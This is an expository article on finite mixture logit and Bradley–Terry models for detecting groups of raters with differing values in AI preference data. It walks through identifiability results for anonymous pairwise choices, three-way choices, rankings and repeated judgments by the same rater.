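# Finite mixture logit models for finding rater groups and value disagreement in AI preference data

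## Pairwise preferences, reward models and finite mixtures

A finite mixture logit is a statistical model of choices by people who belong to a small number of unobserved groups, each with its own preferences. Marketing researchers have used such models to find segments of buyers, and statisticians have used them to find blocs of voters. In AI preference data, the people are raters who compare a language model's responses and say which is better. Developers train language models on these judgments, usually as if all raters had the same preferences. Finite mixture logits don't make that assumption, so researchers can use them to look for groups of raters who want different things.

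### From choices to a reward model

A preference dataset starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a language model. One or more models produce two responses, and a rater picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Training uses a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, usually without the rater's identity.

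A reward model turns such triples into a score $r(x,y)$ for any response to any prompt. Developers typically build one by taking a trained language model, removing its final layer and adding a layer that outputs a single number. They also need a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the probability of a choice as

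$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Over a dataset of $N$ triples, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_n,y_{w,n}) - r(x_n,y_{l,n})\big),$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make this sum as large as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, the whole exercise amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

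Reward models depend heavily on those features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One leaderboard drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in one comparison. A reward model can therefore score a response only by its resemblance to other responses. Developers then use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, so any distortion in the scores affects the language model's behaviour.

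### Where the randomness comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from random utility theory, an account of choice that economists and psychologists developed. Each response has a utility $r(x,y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random term, and the rater picks the response with the higher utility. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. If the terms are normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's model, which is similar.

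The theory does not specify whether the randomness in $\varepsilon$ comes from differences between raters or from variation in each rater's choices. Sun and colleagues describe an interpretation in which each rater is perfectly consistent, with fixed biases towards certain responses, and the randomness comes from drawing a rater from the population. They note that the same Bradley–Terry formula also follows if the randomness arises in each comparison. A predicted probability of 70% can therefore mean that 70% of raters always prefer the first response, which is disagreement between people, or that every rater prefers it seven times out of ten, which is error.

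### The finite mixture logit

A finite mixture makes some of the difference between people explicit. Suppose raters fall into $K$ groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population and has its own reward function $r_k$. If rater $i$ makes $m_i$ choices, the probability of that rater's whole record is

$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y_{w,ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y_{l,ij})\big).$$

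The formula multiplies the probabilities of one rater's choices within each group and then sums over groups, because a rater stays in the same group from one question to the next. When every rater makes a single choice, the product has only one factor, and the formula reduces to an average of $K$ Bradley–Terry probabilities.

Dividing one group's term by the whole sum gives the membership probability, the model's estimate of the probability that rater $i$ belongs to that group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses this ratio to sort raters while training a separate language model for each group. If two groups are the same size, and on each of three questions one group picks the first response 90% of the time and the other 10%, then a rater who picks the first response all three times belongs to the 90%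 group with probability 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the reward functions are known. In practice, fitting the model means estimating the reward functions and memberships together, and the resulting $K$ components need not correspond to real groups of people.

The main alternative is the random coefficients logit, also known as mixed logit, in which preferences vary smoothly. The reward is $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists features of the response and $\beta$ holds one rater's weights on them. The model gives $\beta$ a continuous distribution, often a normal one, and replaces the sum over groups with an integral over $\beta$. Raters might care more or less about brevity, for example, with no gap between those who care and those who don't, so there are no groups to find. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a recent example, MixDPO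 by Imai and colleagues, which averages choice probabilities over a learned distribution of preference sensitivities. A finite mixture of linear rewards is the case in which $\beta$ takes only $K$ values. But assuming separate groups is quite different from assuming smooth variation, and a finite mixture fitted to raters whose preferences vary smoothly will still return $K$ components.

Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class analysis in survey research in 1950, to explain patterns of answers across several questions by membership in a few hidden classes. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, combined latent classes with the logit, giving each segment of households its own model of brand choice and inferring the segments from purchase records. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate*,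 did the same for voters who rank candidates, with components that extend the Plackett–Luce model, the ranking counterpart of Bradley–Terry. All three kinds of data contain several answers, purchases or ranks from each person, which preference datasets for language models often lack.

### What a pooled fit estimates when raters differ

Most reward models fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all raters' choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model, so a single model cannot in general exactly fit the choices of groups with different rewards. For example, suppose half the raters give three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The population then prefers the first response to the second, and the second to the third, 69% of the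 time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both figures must predict that the first is preferred to the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the pooled fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice probabilities. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data.

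What ordering of responses does this compromise produce? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answer for the case in which the data cover all pairs equally and the reward function can take any shape. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model "hidden context", and the rater's identity is one instance. Under hidden context the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives:

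$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses. The name comes from a voting rule, and the result means that a reward model runs a kind of election among its raters without anyone having chosen the rule.

The winner of that election can differ from the response with the highest average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Those users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, while the few low-income users need the information badly. Mentioning the grants therefore has the higher average reward, but leaving them out wins the Borda count. The two orderings agree if deviations from the average reward are independent and identically distributed across responses. Random rating errors might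 plausibly meet that condition, but differences in values between groups will tend to violate it, because a rater who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the pooled one 25.1%. The pooled model's result fell between the other two, which could happen even if all the raters had the same values.

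A Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups and three responses. One group assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two split the rest equally, the Borda count ranks the second response above the first. If the third response makes up 4%, the first ranks above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix this.

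Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion in terms of raters instead of responses. For rewards linear in features, with normally distributed feature differences $X$, they show that the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' $\beta$, with weights

$$w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\beta)\,(1-\sigma(X^\top\beta))\big].$$

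The expression inside the brackets is the variance of a rater's choice. It is largest for raters who are close to indifferent and shrinks towards zero as preferences get stronger, so the pooled fit gives the most weight to the raters who care least. In their two-group example, with illustrative numbers filled in, 70% of raters give an option a reward of 1 relative to the alternative, and 30% give it −10. The average reward is −2.3, but the population chooses the option 51.2% of the time, so the pooled fit gives it a small positive score.

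Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss but not the reward model. It fits rewards that rank the more popular response higher in as many comparisons as possible, rather than matching choice probabilities. This recovers the ordering by average reward if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, that is, if each departure is as common as its mirror image. A normal random coefficients logit satisfies this condition, but a finite mixture often does not. Two equal groups are symmetric around their mean, but a 70/30 split is not. In the example just given, the sign estimator would rank the 51.2% majority's choice higher, so it would also get the ordering by average reward wrong.

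The evidence for the sign estimator comes mostly from simulation. Aouad and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with the survey answers of 200 real people to simulate 200 raters, who each judged 43,834 pairs of responses. Compared with the pooled fit, the sign estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from roughly 13% to under 8%. A mixture with two components also beat the pooled fit, though by less, and results got worse with three or five. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on human feedback, where the estimator also predicted better than the standard method. These tests measure how well a method recovers an average. A method can do that well without identifying who disagrees with whom, which is the purpose of a mixture.

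### Two questions and five kinds of data

A mixture raises two separate questions. The first is whether the data can be used to recover the groups, meaning their number, their sizes and what each one prefers. The second is whether the data can be used to distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from random error in their answers. A researcher could establish that raters differ persistently on some question and still not know whether they form two groups, ten or a continuum. Conversely, a mixture may fit well even if its division between disagreement and error depends only on the assumption that errors are logistic.

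Suppose choices on a question split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that three quite different populations would produce that split: one in which every rater answers at random, one in which half the raters always take each side, and one in which nobody has a preference and the form makes them guess. What a researcher can say about such cases, and about groups, depends mainly on what the raters had the chance to report:

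- Anonymous data consist of choices with no record of which ones came from the same rater, so they show only how often the population prefers one response to another.
- Linked data carry a rater identifier, which ties several choices, usually on different questions, to one person.
- Data with three or more options record a rater's favourite among several responses, or a ranking of them, and Chidambaram and colleagues argue that even one such choice per rater can reveal groups that single pairwise choices leave hidden.
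- Repeated data contain the same rater's answers to the same question on more than one occasion, which gives a direct view of how far that rater's answers vary.
- Data with abstention let a rater decline to choose or declare a tie, and so separate people who have no preference from people who disagree.

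## What can be identified when raters are anonymous

With unlimited anonymous data, a developer would know exactly what share of the population prefers each response to each other response. The groups are identifiable if those shares determine them. This question comes before sample size and fitting methods, because if the shares don't determine the groups, no algorithm can recover the groups from the shares.

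*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions. Let $\theta$ be the model's unknowns, which are each group's rewards and share. The model is identifiable at a true value $\theta^*$ if no other $\theta$ gives the same choice probabilities. For a mixture, values that differ only in how the groups are labelled count as the same, since swapping two groups' names changes nothing about the raters. The model is identifiable outright if this holds at every $\theta^*$. It is generically identifiable if the values where it fails have measure zero, as a line does within a plane, so that a value drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Several results seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions.

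### Opposed raters cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues prove the simplest failure in two lines. Let rewards be linear, $r(x,y) = \beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the features of responses $a$ and $b$. Half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$,

$$P(a \succ b) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\delta) = \tfrac12 .$$

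Every pair splits evenly whatever $\beta$ is, so the whole dataset is as ambiguous as a single evenly split question. The raters may all be clicking at random, or half may firmly want long, cautious answers and the other half short, blunt ones. They could equally disagree about politics instead of length.

Unequal groups don't solve the problem. Take one rater with weights $\beta$ and one with $-\beta$ out of any population, and put two random clickers in their place. The two raters' average choice probability was one half on every pair, and it still is, so the population's choices don't change. Now suppose 75% of raters have weights $\beta$ and 25% have $-\beta$. Replacing the whole minority, together with an equal number from the majority, leaves 50% with weights $\beta$ and 50% who click at random:

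$$0.75\,\sigma(t) + 0.25\,\sigma(-t) \;=\; 0.25 + 0.5\,\sigma(t) \;=\; 0.5\,\sigma(t) + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac12 .$$

No number of anonymous pairwise choices could distinguish these two populations, but a developer would want to treat them very differently. In the first, a quarter of the raters want the opposite of what the majority wants. In the second, nobody disagrees with the majority, but half the raters weren't paying attention.

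The same argument applies when weights vary smoothly. If $f(\beta)$ is the density of weights in the population, then $P(a \succ b) - \tfrac12$ depends only on $f(\beta) - f(-\beta)$. A normal distribution puts some raters at $\beta$ and some at $-\beta$ for every $\beta$, and replacing equal numbers of these opposed raters with indifferent ones leaves every choice probability unchanged. Anonymous pairwise choices therefore can't distinguish a normal distribution of weights from the distribution that results.

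### Why two groups need five items

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise choices if the raters compare at least five items. The question had been open for years because earlier proofs relied on richer data, such as full rankings or several comparisons known to come from the same group.

Counting equations and unknowns explains the number five. Each group gives each of $n$ items its own reward. Only differences in reward matter, so one item's reward can be set to zero in each group, which leaves $n-1$ unknowns per group. The share of the first group is one more unknown, so two groups have $2(n-1)+1$ unknowns in total. Each pair of items has one choice probability, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations. There are at least as many equations as unknowns only when $n \geq 5$.

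| Items | Unknowns | Pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With two groups and four items, there are seven unknowns and six equations, so a continuous range of different mixtures fits the same data. With five items, there is one more equation than there are unknowns. The theorem covers only two groups, but the same count for $K$ groups and $n$ items gives $Kn - 1$ unknowns, so identification requires at least $2K+1$ items, or seven for three groups.

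Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, up to swapping the groups' names, by turning the equations into polynomials and using a general result from algebraic geometry. Counting equations and unknowns isn't enough, because nonlinear equations can have several solutions even when they outnumber the unknowns. The general result is that if a family of polynomial systems has at least two solutions for almost every value of its parameters, and exactly two at one suitably chosen value, then it has exactly two for almost every value. A mixture of two groups always has at least two solutions, the true one and the one with the names swapped, so they only needed to check one suitable case. They gave one group the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (a score is the exponential of a reward), gave the other 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2, and set the first group's share at 30%. Algebra software confirmed that there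 were exactly two solutions. The result extends to larger sets of items by induction, since each further item adds two unknowns and a set of linear equations that almost always determines them.

The theorem and the counterexample are both correct. With five items, a mixture is described by nine numbers. If the second group's rewards are the negatives of the first group's, only five of those numbers are free, so the opposed mixtures form a five-dimensional set with measure zero in the nine-dimensional space. Zhang and colleagues give their own counterexample with equal and opposed groups. They call such cases pathological and suggest that researchers might reasonably assume them away in practice.

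That suggestion is less reassuring when the purpose is to find disagreement about values, because a researcher studying a polarised question would expect to find nearly opposed groups, even though exactly opposed groups are unlikely. Choice probabilities change continuously with the parameters, so a population close to the exceptional set produces nearly the same data as some very different population. The theorem also assumes exactly two groups, with the same rewards for everyone in a group. If rewards vary within each group, some members of one group may be opposed to members of the other, and the cancellation argument applies again.

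### Where the signal lies

In a single Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up. Writing $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, any three responses satisfy

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ C) = \operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) + \operatorname{logit} P(B \succ C).$$

If this holds for every three responses, one reward function fits the data perfectly, so only departures from additivity can provide evidence of a second group in anonymous pairwise data. With five responses, there are ten pair probabilities and a single Bradley–Terry model has four free rewards, which leaves six equations for detecting departures. A second group adds five unknowns, its four rewards and its share of the raters. A two-group model can therefore absorb nearly any departure, whatever its cause, and only one equation remains to test the model.

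Take the earlier example in which half the raters are indifferent, but let the other half care more, with rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for responses A, B and C. The population's choice probabilities are then

$$P(A \succ B) = P(B \succ C) \approx 0.726, \qquad P(A \succ C) \approx 0.749 .$$

A single Bradley–Terry model that matches the 0.726 for both adjacent pairs would predict 0.876 for A over C. The gap is nearly 13 percentage points, and about 80 judgments per pair would put the departure from additivity two standard errors from zero.

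The departure rules out a single Bradley–Terry model, but not shared values. The second "group" in this population consists of random clickers, whose choices don't reflect any values. By the cancellation argument, the same three probabilities would arise if 75% of raters had rewards of 3, 0 and −3 and 25% had the reverse. They would also arise if all raters had rewards of 3, 0 and −3 but each lost concentration and clicked at random on half the questions.

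Other failures of the model also break additivity. Fang and colleagues point to cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, which no set of scores can reproduce. Every rater might have cyclic preferences, or the cycle might come from three equal groups with the firm orderings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. With these groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Additivity can also fail when errors are not logistic. If all raters share the same rewards but make normally distributed errors, as in Thurstone's model, and the adjacent pairs again come out at 0.726, A would beat C 88.6% of the time, not 87.6%. A researcher fitting a mixture of logit models could mistake this small difference for heterogeneity. If errors need not be logistic, we can learn even less about groups from anonymous pairwise choices.

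The example also shows how much harder the problem becomes near the exceptional set. If the rewards of the raters who care are reduced to 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they prefer A to B 57% of the time. The population then prefers A to C 57.3% of the time, while a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the adjacent pairs predicts 57.4%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 2 million judgments of each pair. The misfit is easier to detect when preferences are strong, but less so if the groups nearly balance. If 52% of raters have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 and 48% have the reverse, detecting it takes about 11,000 judgments of each pair. These figures are for detecting that a single Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, and recovering the groups is harder.

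Weak preferences are so uninformative because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \cdots$$

When choices are averaged over raters, the linear term in $t$ depends only on the average reward difference. Differences between raters enter through the cubic term, which is tiny when $t$ is small. There is no squared term, so the variance of rewards across raters, the most natural measure of disagreement, has no separate effect on the choices.

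### What changes with language model data

The five-item theorem assumes a tournament in which every pair of the same five items is compared and each probability is known exactly. Preference datasets for language models are far from meeting these conditions. Raters judge each pair only once or a few times, and most prompts lack even the three connected comparisons needed to check additivity.

Suppose the reward function can vary freely from prompt to prompt, and each prompt has a single pair of responses. One reward function can then match any choice probabilities by setting the gap between the two rewards to the observed log-odds for each prompt, so adding a second group cannot improve the fit. Groups can be identified from such data only if something restricts how rewards vary across prompts.

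The features supply that restriction, because a reward model is one function that all comparisons share, as Fang and colleagues describe it. With linear rewards, the choice probability depends only on the feature difference $\delta$:

$$P(\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma(\beta_k^\top \delta).$$

The log-odds are linear in $\delta$ for a single group but generally curved for a mixture. If half the raters care about length and the other half choose at random, the favoured response never gets more than 75% of the choices, however large the difference in length. We can estimate this curve by pooling comparisons from thousands of different prompts, even though no pair appears twice.

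The evidence for groups then depends on the quality of the features. A flattening curve could mean that half the raters don't care about length. It could also mean that all raters value extra length less and less, which a linear reward can't express. A neural network can learn this nonlinear reward, but it learns its features from the same choices used to identify the groups. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows each item its own unconstrained reward in each group, so it doesn't directly cover linear or neural network rewards. The cancellation argument holds for any features, so a better reward model still can't distinguish opposed raters from random clickers.

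### What a choice among three responses adds

Now show each rater three responses at once and ask for the best. The logit model gives the probability of choosing $a$ from a set $S$ as

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{r(x,b)}} .$$

The table below shows how populations with identical pairwise choices would answer. The rewards for A, B and C are either 3, 0 and −3 or −3, 0 and 3.

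| Population | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All click at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% prefer A, 50% prefer C | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| 50% prefer A, 50% click at random | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer C | 71% | 5% | 24% |

The first two populations give the same answers to every pairwise question, and so do the last two. How often raters choose B, the middle response, distinguishes them. Random clickers choose it a third of the time, while raters with strong and opposed preferences almost never do.

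This works far beyond the example. Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012) that one choice per person can determine the entire distribution of weights, without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for preference data, with four conditions. In plain words:

- Each rater chooses among at least three responses.
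- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- Raters' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of the weights' powers) to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

A short calculation shows why three options differ from two. Start with responses whose features are all zero, so that every rater is indifferent, and change the features of one response by a small amount $\delta$. With two and three options, the probability of choosing that response is, respectively,

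$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^\top\delta] - \tfrac{1}{48}\,\mathbb{E}[(\beta^\top\delta)^3] + \cdots \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13 + \tfrac29\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^\top\delta] + \tfrac{1}{27}\,\mathbb{E}[(\beta^\top\delta)^2] + \cdots$$

The squared term and all higher even powers, which are missing with two options, now appear. The curve of choice probabilities around zero therefore identifies every moment of the weights, and the condition on large weights ensures that these moments determine the distribution. The independence condition keeps the distribution the same as $\delta$ changes.

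Two of the conditions are hard to meet with text. For features to vary freely around zero, the data would need sets of nearly identical responses that differ slightly in every direction the reward model can represent, and there may be thousands of these. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret this condition more loosely, as requiring enough variation along dimensions such as helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence. Independence fails if raters write their own prompts, since people who care about politics tend to ask about politics. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and the squared term is small when $\delta$ is small, so estimates could need very large samples.

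Even with three options, one ambiguity remains. If all raters preferred A but clicked at random half the time, their choices would match the third row of the table exactly. With one choice per person, a mixture of raters cannot be distinguished from a single kind of rater whose preferences change from one question to the next.

### Rankings, and how the results fit together

Zhao, Piech and Xia found in *Learning mixtures of Plackett-Luce models* (2016) that a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ items if $m \le 2k-1$. For two groups, this means that full rankings of three responses aren't enough. This appears to conflict with the result of Fox and co-authors, who needed only the favourite out of three, because a ranking contains more information than a single choice.

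For example, suppose all raters regard B and C as equally good, and groups differ only in how much they like A. In one population, half the raters put A first 20% of the time and the other half put it first 60% of the time. In another, 84% of raters put A first 30% of the time and 16% put it first 92% of the time. Under the Plackett–Luce model, both populations rank A first 40.0% of the time, second 28.3% and third 31.7%. Because B and C are interchangeable, each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other.

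In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general bound with the same construction. If $m-1$ items are tied, the probability of a ranking depends only on the position of the remaining item, so each group's behaviour reduces to a list of $m$ numbers. Any $2k$ such lists must be linearly dependent if $2k$ is greater than $m$, so a mixture of some groups gives the same ranking probabilities as a mixture of others.

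The bound differs from the theorem of Fox and co-authors in two ways. First, it concerns one fixed set of $m$ items, each with a free score, whereas the theorem lets the features vary and uses linear rewards to connect choices from different sets. Second, it concerns identifiability at every parameter value, which a single counterexample disproves. The counterexamples in the proof require $m-1$ tied items, which occur only on a set of measure zero. With three groups and rankings of five items, the bound implies that some parameter values are not identifiable. But the model then has 14 unknowns and 119 independent ranking probabilities, so the bound gives no reason to expect identification to fail at typical values.

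Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two groups is generically identifiable from full rankings of at least four items, and also from choices of the best of three, if the sets of three are drawn from at least four items. Counting also explains the second result. Four items form four sets of three, and each set gives two independent probabilities, so there are eight equations for seven unknowns.

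Identification improves further when raters choose from both pairs and triples. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reports a theorem by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) for two groups of equal size. If raters choose from all the pairs and also from the full set of three, three items are enough to identify the mixture at every parameter value. So when a researcher knows that the groups are equal, adding a single three-way question to the pairs completely resolves the $\beta$ and $-\beta$ problem. If the shares are known but unequal, there are exceptions with three items, but Tang proves that they have measure zero. He conjectures from numerical experiments that they disappear with four items.

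| Each anonymous rater gives | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise choice | Distribution of weights not identifiable (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Linear rewards, any distribution allowed |
| One pairwise choice | Two groups generically identifiable from five items (Zhang and colleagues) | Exactly two groups, all pairs compared |
| One choice from a pair or a triple | Two groups always identifiable from three items (Chierichetti and co-authors) | Shares known to be equal, all pairs and triples offered |
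| One choice among three or more | Distribution of weights identifiable (Fox and co-authors) | Linear rewards, features vary freely and independently of raters |
| A ranking of all $m$ items | $k$ groups not identifiable everywhere if $m \le 2k-1$ (Zhao and co-authors) | One fixed set of items, free scores |
| A ranking of all $m$ items | Two groups generically identifiable if $m \ge 4$ (Zhang and colleagues) | Exactly two groups, free scores |

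Generic results can still be fragile, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. In one population, half the raters rank four responses A–B–C–D and half rank them B–A–D–C. A second population is split evenly between A–B–D–C and B–A–C–D. Rankings of only two or three responses at a time have identical frequencies in the two populations. Both are evenly split over A and B and over C and D. They differ in whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which only rankings of all four responses can show.

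These raters never make errors, so they are a limiting case of the Plackett–Luce model, which allows for some error at any finite reward. When rewards are finite, the two populations can almost always be told apart, by the theorem on choices from sets of three. But if preferences are strong, the evidence consists of rare choices that go against a rater's own ranking, and how to interpret them depends on the model's logistic form. Several choices from the same rater would show directly which opinions go together.

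### Adding responses that no rater has judged

Li and colleagues propose a way round the ranking-length bound. If rankings are too short for the number of groups, a language model can generate extra responses to make them longer. Nobody ranks the additions, and the method simply places them, in no particular order, below all the responses that the raters did rank. A ranking of $m$ responses becomes a partial ranking of $m'$, with probability

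$$\prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r_{(t)}}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r_{(l)}} + Z'} ,$$

where $r_{(t)}$ is the reward of the response in position $t$, and $Z'$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over the generated responses. The number of additions can be large. One of their datasets contains pairwise comparisons from 12 rater profiles, and a ranking long enough to escape the bound for 12 groups would need at least 24 responses, of which the raters compared two.

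The method assumes that raters would have ranked the generated responses last. Li and colleagues argue that this is likely because the responses come from a base model without preference training. They checked the assumption by training ranking models on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. More than 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places. This supports the assumption as an approximation, but the check uses model scores rather than raters' judgments, and as many as 19% of the generated responses may be in the wrong place.

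The larger difficulty is with the claim that adding generated responses makes the mixture identifiable. The proposition requires at least $k$ generated responses whose scores differ from one another in every group. Its proof uses the probability that a given generated response comes first, and the probability that one comes first and another second. Those probabilities would be informative if raters had ranked the generated responses, but in the augmented data none ever comes first, because the method always puts them last. The proof therefore shows that a different dataset, which nobody has collected, would identify the groups. The proof also needs a given response's score to differ between groups, but the proposition assumes only that generated responses differ from one another within each group.

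The generated responses add no information about groups. If every response has a free score, lowering their scores makes $Z'$ smaller and raises the probability of every ranking in the data. The best fit therefore pushes $Z'$ towards zero in every group, where the formula reduces to the Plackett–Luce probability of the original short ranking. Two mixtures that fit the original rankings equally well will also fit the augmented ones equally well.

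In practice, a language model computes the scores from the text, so they can't vary freely. Adding the generated responses can then improve the reward model by teaching it what poor responses look like, which might help explain why Li and colleagues report better results with them. But the method assumes that all raters would reject these responses, so the model learns the same thing from them for every group. Any gain in separating the groups must come from the features and the form of the model. If raters ranked even some of the generated responses, the data would begin to contain the frequencies that the proof relies on.

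## What several comparisons from one rater add

A rater identifier helps reveal groups because one person's choices all reflect that person's taste. Suppose raters fall into two equal groups, one that likes long answers and one that likes short ones, and everyone follows their group's taste 80% of the time. When a question sets a long answer against a short one, the population splits evenly, just as it would if everyone clicked at random, so no number of anonymous choices could reveal the groups. If the same rater answers two such questions, both choices match the rater's taste with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and both go against it with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The two choices therefore favor the same length with probability 0.68, compared with 0.50 for random clickers. With two choices each, about 31 raters would put that difference two standard errors from zero.

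### The correlation between one rater's choices

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be a rater's probabilities of choosing the first response on two questions. They may vary from rater to rater. If a rater's errors on the two questions are independent, then across the population

$$P(\text{first response both times}) = \mathbb{E}[p_1 p_2] = \mathbb{E}[p_1]\,\mathbb{E}[p_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(p_1, p_2).$$

Anonymous data determine only the two averages, but data with rater identifiers also determine the covariance. If every rater has the same probabilities, the covariance is zero, however noisy the answers are.

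The covariance is also informative when preferences are weak. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the rater's reward differences on the two questions and both are small, then $\operatorname{Cov}(p_1,p_2) \approx \operatorname{Cov}(t_1,t_2)/16$. The leading term is now the variance of rewards across raters, which has no separate effect on anonymous choices. In the earlier example, where half the raters were indifferent and the others had rewards of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, detecting any misfit took about 2 million anonymous judgments of each pair. If each rater instead judged two pairs with a reward gap of 0.6, about 8,500 raters would be enough to show that the raters differ.

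With two choices per rater, we can tell from the correlation between them that raters differ, but we still can't tell whether anyone prefers short answers. Suppose half the raters choose the long answer 80% of the time and half click at random. The long answer then wins 65% of the time, and a rater's two choices agree 59% of the time. Both figures would be the same if 85% of raters chose the long answer 71% of the time and the other 15% chose the short answer 71% of the time.

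### How many questions identify the groups

A third question settles this case. In a latent class model with yes-or-no answers, each group has its own probability of a "yes" on each question, and answers are independent within a group. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove that $K$ groups are generically identifiable from

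$$2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$$

or more questions, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. Two groups need three questions, three or four groups need five, and five to eight groups need seven. The theorem doesn't require logistic errors, or even reward functions.

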